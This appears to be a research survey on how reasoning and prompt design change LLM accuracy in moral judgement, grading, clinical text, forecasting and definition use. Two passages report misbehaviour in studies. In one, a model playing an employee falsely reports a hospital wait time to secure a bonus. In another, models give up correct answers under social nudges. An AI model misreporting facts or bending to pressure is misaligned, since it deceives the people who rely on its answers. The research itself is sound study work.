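Suppose a model is 70% accurate without reasoning and 80% accurate with it, and that it already reasons on 90% of texts with the plain prompt. Its accuracy with that prompt is then 79%. An instruction that makes it reason on every text raises accuracy by only one point, to 80%, even though reasoning adds ten points compared with not reasoning.

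Switching off the reasoning mode does not solve this problem. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined what six models wrote before their answers. A response counted as containing reasoning if it had even one step of inference, such as calculating, comparing or applying a rule. By this standard, "The speaker blames bankers for ordinary people's troubles, so it is populist" contains reasoning, but "The answer is populist" does not. GPT-5.5 sorted the responses, and its decisions matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

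With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Visible reasoning was less common on multiple-choice questions and least common on yes-or-no questions. For the five models whose reasoning mode could be switched off completely, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from almost zero to about 40%. Their accuracy fell by about 15 points on open-ended questions but changed little on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

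Judgement tasks usually permit only a few labels, so a researcher has a fairly good chance of getting answers without visible reasoning, but someone has to read the outputs to check. A model that outputs only a label may still have reasoned first, because some commercial models hide their reasoning from the user and a few don't let the user turn it off.

### Moral judgements with and without reasoning

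*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared the two modes in five recent models, changing only the setting that controls reasoning. The 100 scenarios included runaway trolleys, harmless taboos, and current issues such as autonomous weapons. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode, giving a verdict, then the ethical framework it had used (such as utilitarian or deontological) and a short explanation. Madur took the majority of the three answers.

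| Model | Mean reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Stated framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning rarely changed a verdict, and some of the changes are probably noise, since up to 7 of a model's 100 verdicts varied even when the reasoning setting stayed the same. Agreement among the five models was nearly the same without reasoning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78) and with it (0.79). Reasoning changed the stated framework more often than the verdict, so the models sometimes gave a different reason for the same verdict.

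This flat result means different things for different models. Claude's 33 tokens are about 25 words, too few for much deliberation, while Qwen wrote about 80 times as much. Gemini's setting without reasoning still used a minimal amount, because Google does not let users turn reasoning off completely for that model. The scenarios have no correct answers, so the study can show that verdicts changed but not whether they improved.

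On the 21 scenarios that had divided the models without reasoning, reasoning raised the average number of agreeing pairs of models from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Some increase was likely by chance, however, because these scenarios were selected for disagreement. Similarly, the 79 scenarios with unanimous verdicts could only lose agreement, and four did. Madur also found that reasoning made three models more consistent when details such as a person's race or nationality changed. This test had only ten sets of scenarios, and with reasoning DeepSeek was consistent on two more sets, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen on one more each.

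Reasoning can also make a model easier to sway. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,000 two-option questions from the ETHICS dataset and 1,000 factual questions, then repeated each question with a nudge, a remark that experts or most people favour one of the options, with no reason given. Sometimes the nudge favoured the option that the dataset labels correct, and sometimes the other one.

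On the moral questions, the models abandoned 37.1% of their correct answers after a strong misleading nudge without a chain of thought, and 50.7% with one. Reasoning also increased the share of wrong answers that they corrected after a helpful nudge, from 36.8% to 51.0%. So it made them more responsive to nudges in general, but no better at telling good advice from bad. An instruction to ignore outside opinion cut both rates to about 17%.

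Kim and Flanigan also read 500 chains of thought from cases where a model had given up a correct answer. In 81.6% of the moral cases, the nudge had distorted the reasoning itself. In another 16.0%, the model reasoned to the correct answer but then gave the one the nudge favoured. This second pattern was more common on factual questions, at 34.8%.

The averages depend heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which abandoned 11.5% of its correct moral answers without a chain of thought and 90.7% with one. Excluding that model, the average rises only from 40.4% to 45.7%. Three of the other models were misled less often with a chain of thought. But the rate roughly tripled in GPT-4o, from 13.1% to 34.1%, and in Llama-3.1-70B, so the problem also affected stronger models.

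A more serious concern is that the models' accuracy on the moral questions before any nudge was 50.3%, about what guessing would give. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, we should expect it to abandon "correct" and "wrong" answers at the same rate. Even GPT-4o scored only 48.6%, which suggests a problem with the questions or their labels. The study is therefore good evidence that reasoning can make a model more susceptible to pressure, but weak evidence that models can't distinguish good moral advice from bad.

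Moral reasoning had a better effect in *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which compared what models judge to be right with what they choose when they play the person in the situation. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital that will receive a bonus if the average emergency-room wait is below 30 minutes. The true average is 38 minutes, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. OLMo-3-7B consistently chose to report 38 when asked what Dana should do, but when it was told that it was Dana and had to reply with a single letter, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

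Reblitz-Richardson then had two models that showed this gap reason about what was at stake before acting. As a control, the same models restated the situation in detail without evaluating it, under the same length limit. Compared with the control, moral reasoning cut the probability of the wrongful option by 28% in OLMo-3 and by 70% in Llama-3.1-8B, so the improvement came from the content of the reasoning and not just from writing more text. OLMo-3 usually reached the length limit before finishing, which may be one reason it improved less.

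On OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson also tried extending the restatement with one sentence that named the moral norm at stake. This alone produced about a third of the effect of reasoning, although the estimate is uncertain (18–64%). The model's separate judgements show that it already had knowledge of the norm, so the added sentence seems to have brought that knowledge into use.

Reasoning did not always lead the models to protect people. In another set of scenarios, where obeying a written approval rule would let someone come to harm, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards obeying the rule. The effect on Llama-3.1 was about a seventh as large, and the model moved towards contacting the person who could give approval, which would not have prevented the harm in time.

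### Grading and checking

Reasoning has a clearer benefit when a judgement involves checking something. *RUBRICEVAL*, by Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), tests whether models can tell if a chatbot's reply meets a particular requirement, such as covering a topic, keeping to a length limit or staying in a role. The researchers compared an immediate verdict with one that the model gave after writing a rationale. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on replies that meet the requirement and on replies that don't:

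| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements at once, verdict only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| All requirements at once, rationale first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One requirement at a time, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One requirement at a time, rationale first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Writing a rationale added 7 to 9 points, and checking one requirement at a time added 7 to 12. Neither model has a trained reasoning mode, so in the verdict-only condition they probably did answer without reasoning.

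The labels may favour reasoning, however. AI models wrote rationales before assigning them, and two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, decided the hardest cases. A judge that reasons may agree with these labels partly because it makes the same mistakes as the models that produced them. Two human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample of 160 labels, so shared mistakes remain possible.

*Rethinking LLM Judges* compared models' scores for solutions to competition mathematics problems with human grades. Letting the models reason freely did not significantly change their agreement with the graders and often made their scores less consistent. Carefully structured reasoning often improved agreement, most of all for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The most reliable method was to have the model compare the student's solution with a reference answer, which was among the top three methods for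 all five models and the best for three of them. A reference answer gives the model information about the specific problem, which a general instruction to reason does not.

A follow-up, *Mixture of Graders*, tested 13 grading methods and found that the best one for a given problem differed from the best overall in 76% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure would be about 92% if all 13 were equally good and differed only by chance. A small model trained to choose a method for each problem did better than always using the method that was best overall, which is stronger evidence that different problems suit different methods.

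Giving a model more steps to follow does not always help. RAND, a US research organisation, found that a single rubric reduced grading errors more than complicated procedures did, and that splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse. This seems to conflict with *RUBRICEVAL*, where checking one requirement at a time helped. One possible explanation is that a model can check a length limit without considering the rest of a reply, but may have to consider several criteria together to judge the quality of an argument.

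*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) describes a similar division among tasks. Reasoning helped models judge answers in mathematics and programming, where they had to check intermediate steps. It made little difference when the better answer was obvious, and sometimes it led models to consider irrelevant factors and choose worse answers. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested models as judges of responses to images and text, reasoning modes also helped more with judging checkable reasoning than open-ended writing. Models with 8 billion parameters improved on both, but larger ones gained little, perhaps because they could already apply the criteria without a reasoning mode.

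### Clinical judgements

Doctors' notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, and interpreting them takes expert judgement. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks with real clinical text in nine languages. When asked to reason step by step, 82 of the models scored lower on average. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.6, while weaker models generally lost more. The other 13 models improved by at most 2.2 points.

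The losses were larger when the reasoning was longer and smaller when it included more of the medical concepts in the note. This suggests that some models' reasoning strayed from the note. But harder cases also tend to have longer reasoning, so length may not be the cause.

These results do not show that clinical judgement is better without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers whether or not the prompt asks it to, so its drop in performance reflects the effect of asking for extra reasoning. The tasks also included summarising notes and extracting names and events, where a long explanation can interfere with the required format. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time, which suggests that other models had trouble with formatting.

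Reasoning seems more useful when a clinical question requires combining several facts. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) used 301 questions about patients' records and found that a chain of thought helped at most levels of complexity. For questions that required three reasoning steps, it raised the number of correct answers from five to seven in a trial with 22 questions, but slightly lowered accuracy in the full study.

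Reasoning step by step can also stop a model from using knowledge it has. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's medical model MedGemma on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Its accuracy was 47.6% when it answered directly and 41.9% with a chain of thought. Reasoning corrected 512 wrong answers but turned 750 correct ones wrong. In one case, the model identified organophosphate poisoning and named the antidote, atropine, but then continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

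Some of the loss may have come from the test itself, which limited responses to 256 tokens (fewer than 200 words) and counted any response without a readable answer as wrong. Prompt wording also mattered almost as much as the reasoning, since a more minimal prompt for a direct answer scored only 43.0%.

Sadanandan and Behzadan then skipped the written response and took the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its next token. Accuracy rose to 51.8%, higher than with any prompt they tried. The model had the information to answer at least some of the questions it got wrong in writing, so elicitation was a bottleneck. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 64.5% by this method. The researchers compare this with its written score of 38.2%, but that score comes from a different test, so the comparison does not show how much knowledge the larger model failed to express.

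## Forecasting prompts scored against real events

Forecasting is a judgement task in which events supply the correct answers, so no human labellers are needed. If a prompt fails to improve a model's forecasts of which companies will go bankrupt by December, disagreement among labellers cannot be the reason. A researcher can also choose events that happened after the model's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorised the outcomes.

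Chance still limits the score. Events with a true probability of 70% fail to happen about three times in ten, however good the forecaster is, so a good prompt can look bad on a small set of questions. Some questions are also close to coin flips. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that several leading forecasting systems did no better than chance at predicting whether share prices would rise. No prompt could help much on such questions.

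### The Brier score

Researchers usually measure forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a model gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their mean, the Brier score, is 0.163. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

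Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises this to 0.25, which is no better than answering 50%. In general, a forecast that differs from the true probability by $d$ adds $d^2$ to the expected score.

A low score can also come from a dataset in which most events don't happen. If 10% of the events happen, a model that answers 10% every time scores 0.09 without distinguishing any event from another. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with this kind of base-rate forecast.

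### Thirty-eight prompts and one hundred questions

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, took 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data. The questions included whether Ukraine would regain Crimea before the end of 2024 and whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B answered from the question alone, without searching for news.

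The plain prompt, or control, asked only for a probability between 0% and 100% in a fixed format. Each of the other 37 prompts added or changed one idea. Some ideas, such as chain of thought, came from research on language models, and others, such as starting with how often similar events happen, came from research on human forecasters. A few prompts promised a tip or made an emotional appeal.

The four models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, not far below the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The table shows how some of the prompts changed the score, and how far the forecasts were from 50% on average:

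| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | – | 13.4 |
| In how many of 100 similar cases would it happen? | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Chain of thought | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| "You are a superforecaster" | −0.001 | 17.1 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them, select one | +0.033 | 17.5 |

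With 37 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about two prompts would seem to have an effect even if none did. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. The "100 similar cases" prompt had the third-smallest p-value, about 0.010, so its corrected value is 0.010 × 37/3, or about 0.13. After correction, only the last two prompts in the table differed significantly from the plain prompt, and both made forecasts worse.

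The researchers seem to have applied the correction twice, because their table gives the p-value for the "100 similar cases" prompt as 0.128 before correction and 0.774 after. Applying it once leaves the same two prompts significant. They also report that no other prompt differed significantly before correction. That appears to be wrong, because by their own test statistics four prompts significantly beat the plain prompt at that stage, including the ones on base rates and chain of thought.

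A simpler analysis favoured the "100 similar cases" prompt, the "base rate first" prompt and one that asked for a general principle, even after correction for multiple tests. It treated every forecast as independent, although the four models' scores on a question all depend on the same outcome. The main analysis is more trustworthy because it allowed for differences between questions. Its 95% interval for each prompt was about ±0.011 before correction for multiple tests, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

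In a second study, the researchers tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the most promising ideas from the first study. Others came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools or from published forecasting systems. None of the 18 significantly improved on the plain prompt.

Combining base rates with chain of thought left the score unchanged, although each alone had seemed to lower it by 0.011. Reusing the questions should have favoured the combined prompts, because the researchers had picked the techniques in them by their results on those questions. The two extra models may partly explain why the combination didn't help, but some of the earlier gains were probably luck.

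One prompt in the second study did significant harm, raising the score by 0.023. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, wrote it. The model had to state the odds of an event, think of two or three statements that would change those odds if true, give new odds for each, and settle on a final figure. It did not have to estimate how likely the statements were, so a far-fetched one could count as much as a probable one. It also had to give its final odds as a percentage, and mixing the two formats may have caused errors.

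### How a Bayesian prompt could make forecasts worse

The Bayesian prompt instructed the model to start with a prior probability based on historical data or general knowledge. The model then had to give an updated probability after each piece of more specific information about the case.

This is a sound procedure for someone who receives evidence. But the models had only the question, so they had to supply the evidence from memory and could easily count one fact several times. Suppose a model starts at even odds and lists three reasons, each of which would double the odds by itself. Multiplying the three doublings gives odds of 8:1, or 89%. If all three reasons restate the same fact, the odds should be 2:1, or 67%, and the mistake adds about 0.05 to the expected Brier score.

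The forecasts fit this account, since the Bayesian prompt moved them further from 50% than any other prompt. But overconfidence alone is a poor explanation for the harm from proposing and selecting answers, because chain of thought produced forecasts almost as far from 50% and still had a slightly better Brier score than the plain prompt. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without being able to reason that way.

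Murphy tested explicit Bayesian updating with real evidence. For 80 questions, Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical if it were not. A formula then combined the ratings by Bayes' rule. The best version of this method scored 0.117 after conversion from Murphy's index to Brier scores, where lower is better. A model that revised its probability in its own way from the same evidence scored 0.088.

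The best formula gave each batch only about a third of its full weight, as we would expect if the batches repeated each other or the ratings were poor. Murphy chose that weight on the same 80 questions, which should have made the formula look more accurate than it is. This experiment did the arithmetic outside the model, so it does not show what went wrong with the Bayesian prompt.

### Earlier tests of superforecasting strategies

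Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, had already found that prompting a model to use forecasting strategies could make its forecasts worse. They tested Google's PaLM 2 on questions from a prediction market where Google employees trade play money. The basic prompt scored 0.122 and the human traders 0.133, where lower is better. Arguing both sides scored 0.155, starting from base rates 0.156, averaging several personas 0.171, and breaking the event into steps 0.190. Adding news headlines to the prompt made little difference (0.124).

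Pratt and colleagues attribute this to PaLM 2's tendency to give low probabilities when it answered immediately, which helped because most of the events did not happen. When they reversed the questions, the average probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to only 86%. Asking for a rationale raised the probabilities. When they gave equal weight to events that happened and events that didn't, the human traders did best, and the personas beat the basic prompt.

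That is only part of the explanation. The published scores imply that about a quarter of the events happened, so answering 25% every time would have scored about 0.19. The basic prompt did much better overall and beat that constant forecast both on events that happened and on those that did not, so PaLM 2 could tell to some extent which events would happen. Weighting the two groups equally also rewards inflated probabilities when most events don't happen, so it helps to diagnose a bias but is not a better measure of accuracy.

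Good forecasting advice can affect a model and its users differently. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights on a certain day. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo prompted with ten principles of superforecasting. Another could consult the same model told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group could consult an older, weaker model told not to give forecasts.

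Participants' average standardised absolute error (not the Brier score) was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the deliberately poor one. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. However, one question strongly affected these results. It asked about Bitcoin's computing power, which some participants may have confused with its price. Without that question, the errors were 0.67, 0.40 and 0.47, and the superforecasting assistant was significantly better than the poor one. The researchers decided to exclude the question after seeing the data.

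The assistants' own forecasts differed much more. When asked directly, the superforecasting version was closer to the truth than the poor version on all six questions. Its forecast for the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea was 20% too high, while the poor version's was 471% too high. The prompts clearly changed the model's forecasts, but we can't tell whether the good advice helped or the gap came only from the bad advice doing harm, because the same model wasn't tested with a plain prompt.

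### Search, structure and training

Adding these strategies to the prompt would change little if the models already used them well. The models in the 38-prompt study probably knew about base rates, but their scores were too close to 0.25 to suggest that they used them well on every question. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5, and similarly found that neither a prompt about similar past studies nor one about several scenarios systematically improved predictions of experimental results. Claude Fable 5 may already consider past studies and multiple scenarios without being told.

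Missing information is a better-supported explanation. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that searches the news and chooses each query based on earlier results. On ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, searching lowered the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085 when the model did not see the market price. On a broader set, it lowered the score only from 0.123 to 0.114, and a weaker search with queries fixed in advance barely helped (0.122). About 1.65% of the search results revealed information from after the forecast date, which may have improved the scores slightly.

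*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model was right 86–94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26–33% of the time when they did not. Questions whose answers appear in the news may be easier. But in a larger version of the model, reasoning before answering raised accuracy by only 1.9 points over answering immediately. When the immediate answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not among the model's likely candidates, so a prompt about how to reason could not have done much for those questions.

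More information does not always help. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that news sometimes made forecasts worse because models gave too much weight to rumours or recent events. Alur and colleagues found that a model given the market price but no search scored 0.103, which is worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by repeating the price.

This fits the third explanation, that a single prompt is a poor way to carry out a good strategy. Murphy's system has the model keep a written record of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions, and revise it after each search. Compared with the same search system without the record, this lowered the Brier score on market questions from 0.045 to 0.025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.044 to 0.028 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 did not benefit. The record may have helped the Gemini models weigh evidence or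 choose better searches, but the experiment could not separate the two effects.

Averaging several forecasts is a simpler remedy. Suppose two runs give 40% and 80%. If the event happens, their scores average 0.20, while the averaged forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.40, while the averaged forecast scores 0.36. The averaged forecast can never score worse than the average of the separate scores. Asking a model to judge between forecasts has no such guarantee. Alur and colleagues found that it did worse than a simple average because the model gave outliers too much weight. The prompt that made a model propose five answers and select one may have done harm for the same reason.

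Alur and colleagues also found that models tend to hedge towards 50%. Changing the prompt mostly didn't help, but a statistical correction that pushes forecasts away from 50% did. The correction adds no facts about the event, so this part of the problem is elicitation. Their complete system, which combines search, further checking of disagreements and this correction, scored 0.108 on the original ForecastBench questions, statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' 0.111. Murphy found no clear benefit from a similar correction with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer models may need it less.

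Training can also help. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a model trained to use forecasts and reasoning from related questions improved on the raw forecasts by about 9%, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.1 prompted with the same material. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that rewarding models for good Brier scores as well as correct answers improves accuracy. It also reports that using a separate program to correct a model's probabilities worked better than training the model specifically to forecast. Researchers have yet to compare the two approaches with the same model, data and computing power.

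## Control prompts: invented theories, the model's own explanations and source definitions

A theory prompt differs from a plain prompt in several ways. For example, a page on focalization makes the prompt longer, mentions literary theory, signals that the question is about the narrator, and states Genette's definitions. Any of these could explain a rise in accuracy. If accuracy stays flat, the definitions may have helped while the extra length cancelled the gain.

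Control prompts separate these effects by changing one feature of the prompt at a time. A page of the same length about poetic metre keeps the scholarly tone but removes the relevant content. The instruction "use Genette's theory" keeps only the cue. A researcher can also have the model write the definitions itself, which limits the content to what the model already knows.

### Instructions for the wrong task

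An early experiment of this kind used deliberately wrong instructions. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) had models decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" does not follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet".

They wrote more than 30 prompts. Some contained the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that...?" Others contained a wrong one, such as whether the second sentence paraphrased the first or whether the text was sports news. A third group had an irrelevant remark between the two sentences, such as one about boiling fish flakes for stock, and the last group added no words. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to every prompt.

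When the models also received labelled examples, the irrelevant remarks worked about as well as the correct instructions, even for GPT-3, the largest model tested. Without examples, T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% with one of the correct questions and also with "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that judged the grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

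Most prompts without any added words did far worse, so the models were not simply ignoring those words. But the permitted answers mattered more than the instructions. Swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered one small model's median accuracy by 22 points after 32 examples. The models probably recognised a familiar task from two sentences followed by a yes-or-no answer, whatever the instructions said.

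These models are very old, and T0++ already did significantly better on average with correct instructions than with any other group of prompts when it was given no examples. Still, a researcher who had tried only the correct question would have attributed the 78% to its wording.

### Real theories, invented theories and bare names

Control prompts are more informative when the theory prompt has improved accuracy. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) uses theories from pragmatics, the study of how people mean more than they literally say. Its 520 multiple-choice questions cover irony, metaphor, indirect requests, polite lies and evasive or otherwise uncooperative replies. In one, a man called Nate is getting ready to leave home when his wife gestures towards a full garbage bag and asks whether he is going out. The right answer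 is that she wants him to take the garbage out, and one wrong answer is that she wants to know his plans.

One prompt summarised the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and suitably informative. When a remark seems to break one of these maxims, they look for another meaning that would make it cooperative. A second prompt summarised relevance theory, according to which listeners look for an interpretation whose effect on their thinking justifies the effort of reaching it. Two shorter prompts only named a theory and told the model to reason in line with it.

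Sato and colleagues then added three kinds of control. The first named a well-known but irrelevant theory: graph theory, computational complexity theory, or X-bar theory, which describes how phrases are built. The second used two invented theories of pragmatics. In "Majoritarian Consensus Pragmatics", a remark means whatever most people take it to mean. In "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", meaning depends on how far apart the speakers stand, so anything said within 50 centimetres is a command. For the third, they told the model to make a plan and then carry it out.

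The table shows the average accuracy of the six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, phi-4, two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B):

| Theory or method | Named only | Summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Grice | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| Relevance theory | 72.8% | 77.0% |
| Majoritarian (invented) | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| Distance (invented) | 71.8% | 67.8% |
| Computational complexity | 67.9% | – |
| Graph theory | 66.9% | – |
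| X-bar theory | 65.1% | – |
| Answer only | 71.1% | – |
| Chain of thought | 70.8% | – |
| Plan, then solve | 70.7% | – |

The summary of Grice's theory helped all six models, adding 3.5 to 9.6 points over the better baseline (answering directly or chain of thought). The summary of relevance theory helped five of them. No control prompt did better than either summary in any model, so extra length, a scholarly tone and a request to reason do not explain the gains.

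Naming a real theory raised accuracy by only about two points over chain of thought, and naming an invented one raised it by about one. In four of the six models, naming the invented distance theory worked better than naming at least one of the real theories. Perhaps the word "pragmatic" was enough to signal that the question concerned implied meaning. Chance could explain many of these differences, since one or two points amount to five to ten questions per model.

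The well-known irrelevant theories lowered accuracy by three to six points compared with chain of thought. Describing the distance theory also lowered accuracy. Phi-4 scored 80.4% with only the theory's name and 67.8% with the description. The models evidently used a theory's content even when that content was absurd.

It is less clear which part of Grice's theory helped. According to the summary in the prompt, when a remark seems to break a maxim, the speaker "must mean something more or different than the literal meaning". This is a strong hint on a test where the literal reading is often among the wrong answers. The average rose most on irony, from 61.7% with chain of thought to 75.3%, and least on polite lies, from 81.2% to 83.0%. One sentence warning against literal readings might have helped as much as the whole summary, but the experiment did not include such a prompt.

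The experiment also does not show whether the models lacked the theory. GPT-4o scored 87.7% with chain of thought, 90.2% with Grice's name and 94.0% with the summary. GPT-4o's training data surely included text about Grice, but the name alone may not have elicited everything the model had learned about him. Alternatively, the summary may have helped by selecting the points that matter for this test. Putting GPT-4o's own summary of Grice in the prompt would have helped distinguish these explanations.

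### The model's own explanation and the source definition

A model's own explanation resembles a source definition in form, length and subject, but it can contain only knowledge the model already has. Comparing their effects therefore helps show whether knowledge or elicitation is the limit. If the model's explanation helps about as much as the source definition, the model had the knowledge but the plain prompt did not elicit it. If only the source definition helps, the model probably lacked something the source supplied.

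The model has to write its explanation without seeing the source or any labelled examples, because these could give it new information, as they could in the grammar experiments by Scheinberg and colleagues.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* made the comparison on vocabulary that no model could have learned. The researchers fixed the terms of a fictional trading desk and a fictional restaurant group before generating texts and questions. Of the 761 questions, 461 were about ordinary words with a new meaning, 158 about invented words and 142 about words in their usual sense. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered each question without a definition and then with each of three texts: the source definition, a paraphrase that a model had written from the source, and DeepSeek's own explanation of the term, which it wrote after being told only what kind of business the term came from.

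| Text in the prompt | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | – | – |
| Source definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| Paraphrase of the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| Own explanation | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

The source definition corrected 91% of DeepSeek's 229 errors. The model's own explanations also changed many answers, but they made almost as many right answers wrong as they corrected. So the source definition helped because of its content, not because the prompt contained a definition-like text or reminded the model to think about the term. DeepSeek could use the right definition very well when it was given one but could not produce it, as we would expect if knowledge was the bottleneck.

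Giving DeepSeek its own explanations of the terms corrected 86 of 229 errors. The researchers also had it answer each question ten more times without a definition, and taking the most common of those ten answers corrected 87 of the same errors. There is therefore little reason to credit the content of the explanations, or to conclude from the 86 corrections that DeepSeek had hidden knowledge of the terms.

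The 79 new errors are more revealing, because DeepSeek had answered those questions correctly without help. When a question redefines a word, the model's explanation is likely to give the usual meaning, which puts more weight on the wrong rule in the mixture-of-rules formula. Some of the 79 errors were probably ordinary variation between answers, but a model's own explanation can mislead it when it would otherwise have been right. If the explanation doesn't help, that is weaker evidence of missing knowledge when nobody has checked the explanation's quality.

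DeepSeek could also have used the source definition to choose answers by matching words, because on most questions the correct option shared more words with the paraphrase than the other options did. On the 180 questions where word overlap with the three texts did not single out any option, accuracy was 61.7% without a definition, 91.1% with the source definition and 54.4% with the model's own explanation. The source definition therefore helped even without this clue, although subtler clues may have remained. With its own explanation, DeepSeek made 28 new errors and corrected 15 earlier ones, so some of the apparent harm may be chance.

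### Community glossaries and real contracts

The same study repeated the comparison on real documents. On terms from Reddit communities' glossaries, DeepSeek's own explanation lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 61.6%, while the glossary entry raised it to 93.2%. On terms from the documentation of a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange, DeepSeek's explanation raised accuracy from 67.2% to 74.0%, and the source entry raised it to 94.0%. Some of this public documentation may have been in DeepSeek's training data. If so, the model had a little relevant knowledge that the plain prompt did not elicit, but lacked most of what it needed.

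Contracts gave a weaker result. One distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The question was whether this duty covers a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. A reader who sees only the reporting clause has no reason to suspect the narrow meaning, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly until it was given the definition.

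Across 1,500 such questions, however, the contracts' definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%. They corrected 163 of its 320 errors and caused 83 new ones. Even a correct definition can leave out needed information, because some definitions refer to parts of the contract that the model did not see. In one case, the answer depended on an exhibit removed from the public version.

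A separate set of 671 contract questions focused more directly on the definitions. On these, the contracts' own wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%, and a model's paraphrase of that wording raised it to 90.3%. A definition therefore helps much more when the answer depends on it. Neither contract test included the model's own explanation, so neither measures how much the model already knew about ordinary contract terms.

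Faulty answer keys are another problem, because models wrote most of the questions and answers. Two models independently checked 20 questions from each collection against the sources. Both supported the stored answer on 18 of the fictional-business questions, 13 of the contract questions, 5 of the exchange questions and 3 of the Reddit questions. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 of these questions, mostly ones the checking models had disagreed on, and judged 14 invalid or unsupported by the source. These were unusually doubtful cases, so the share of bad questions overall is probably lower.

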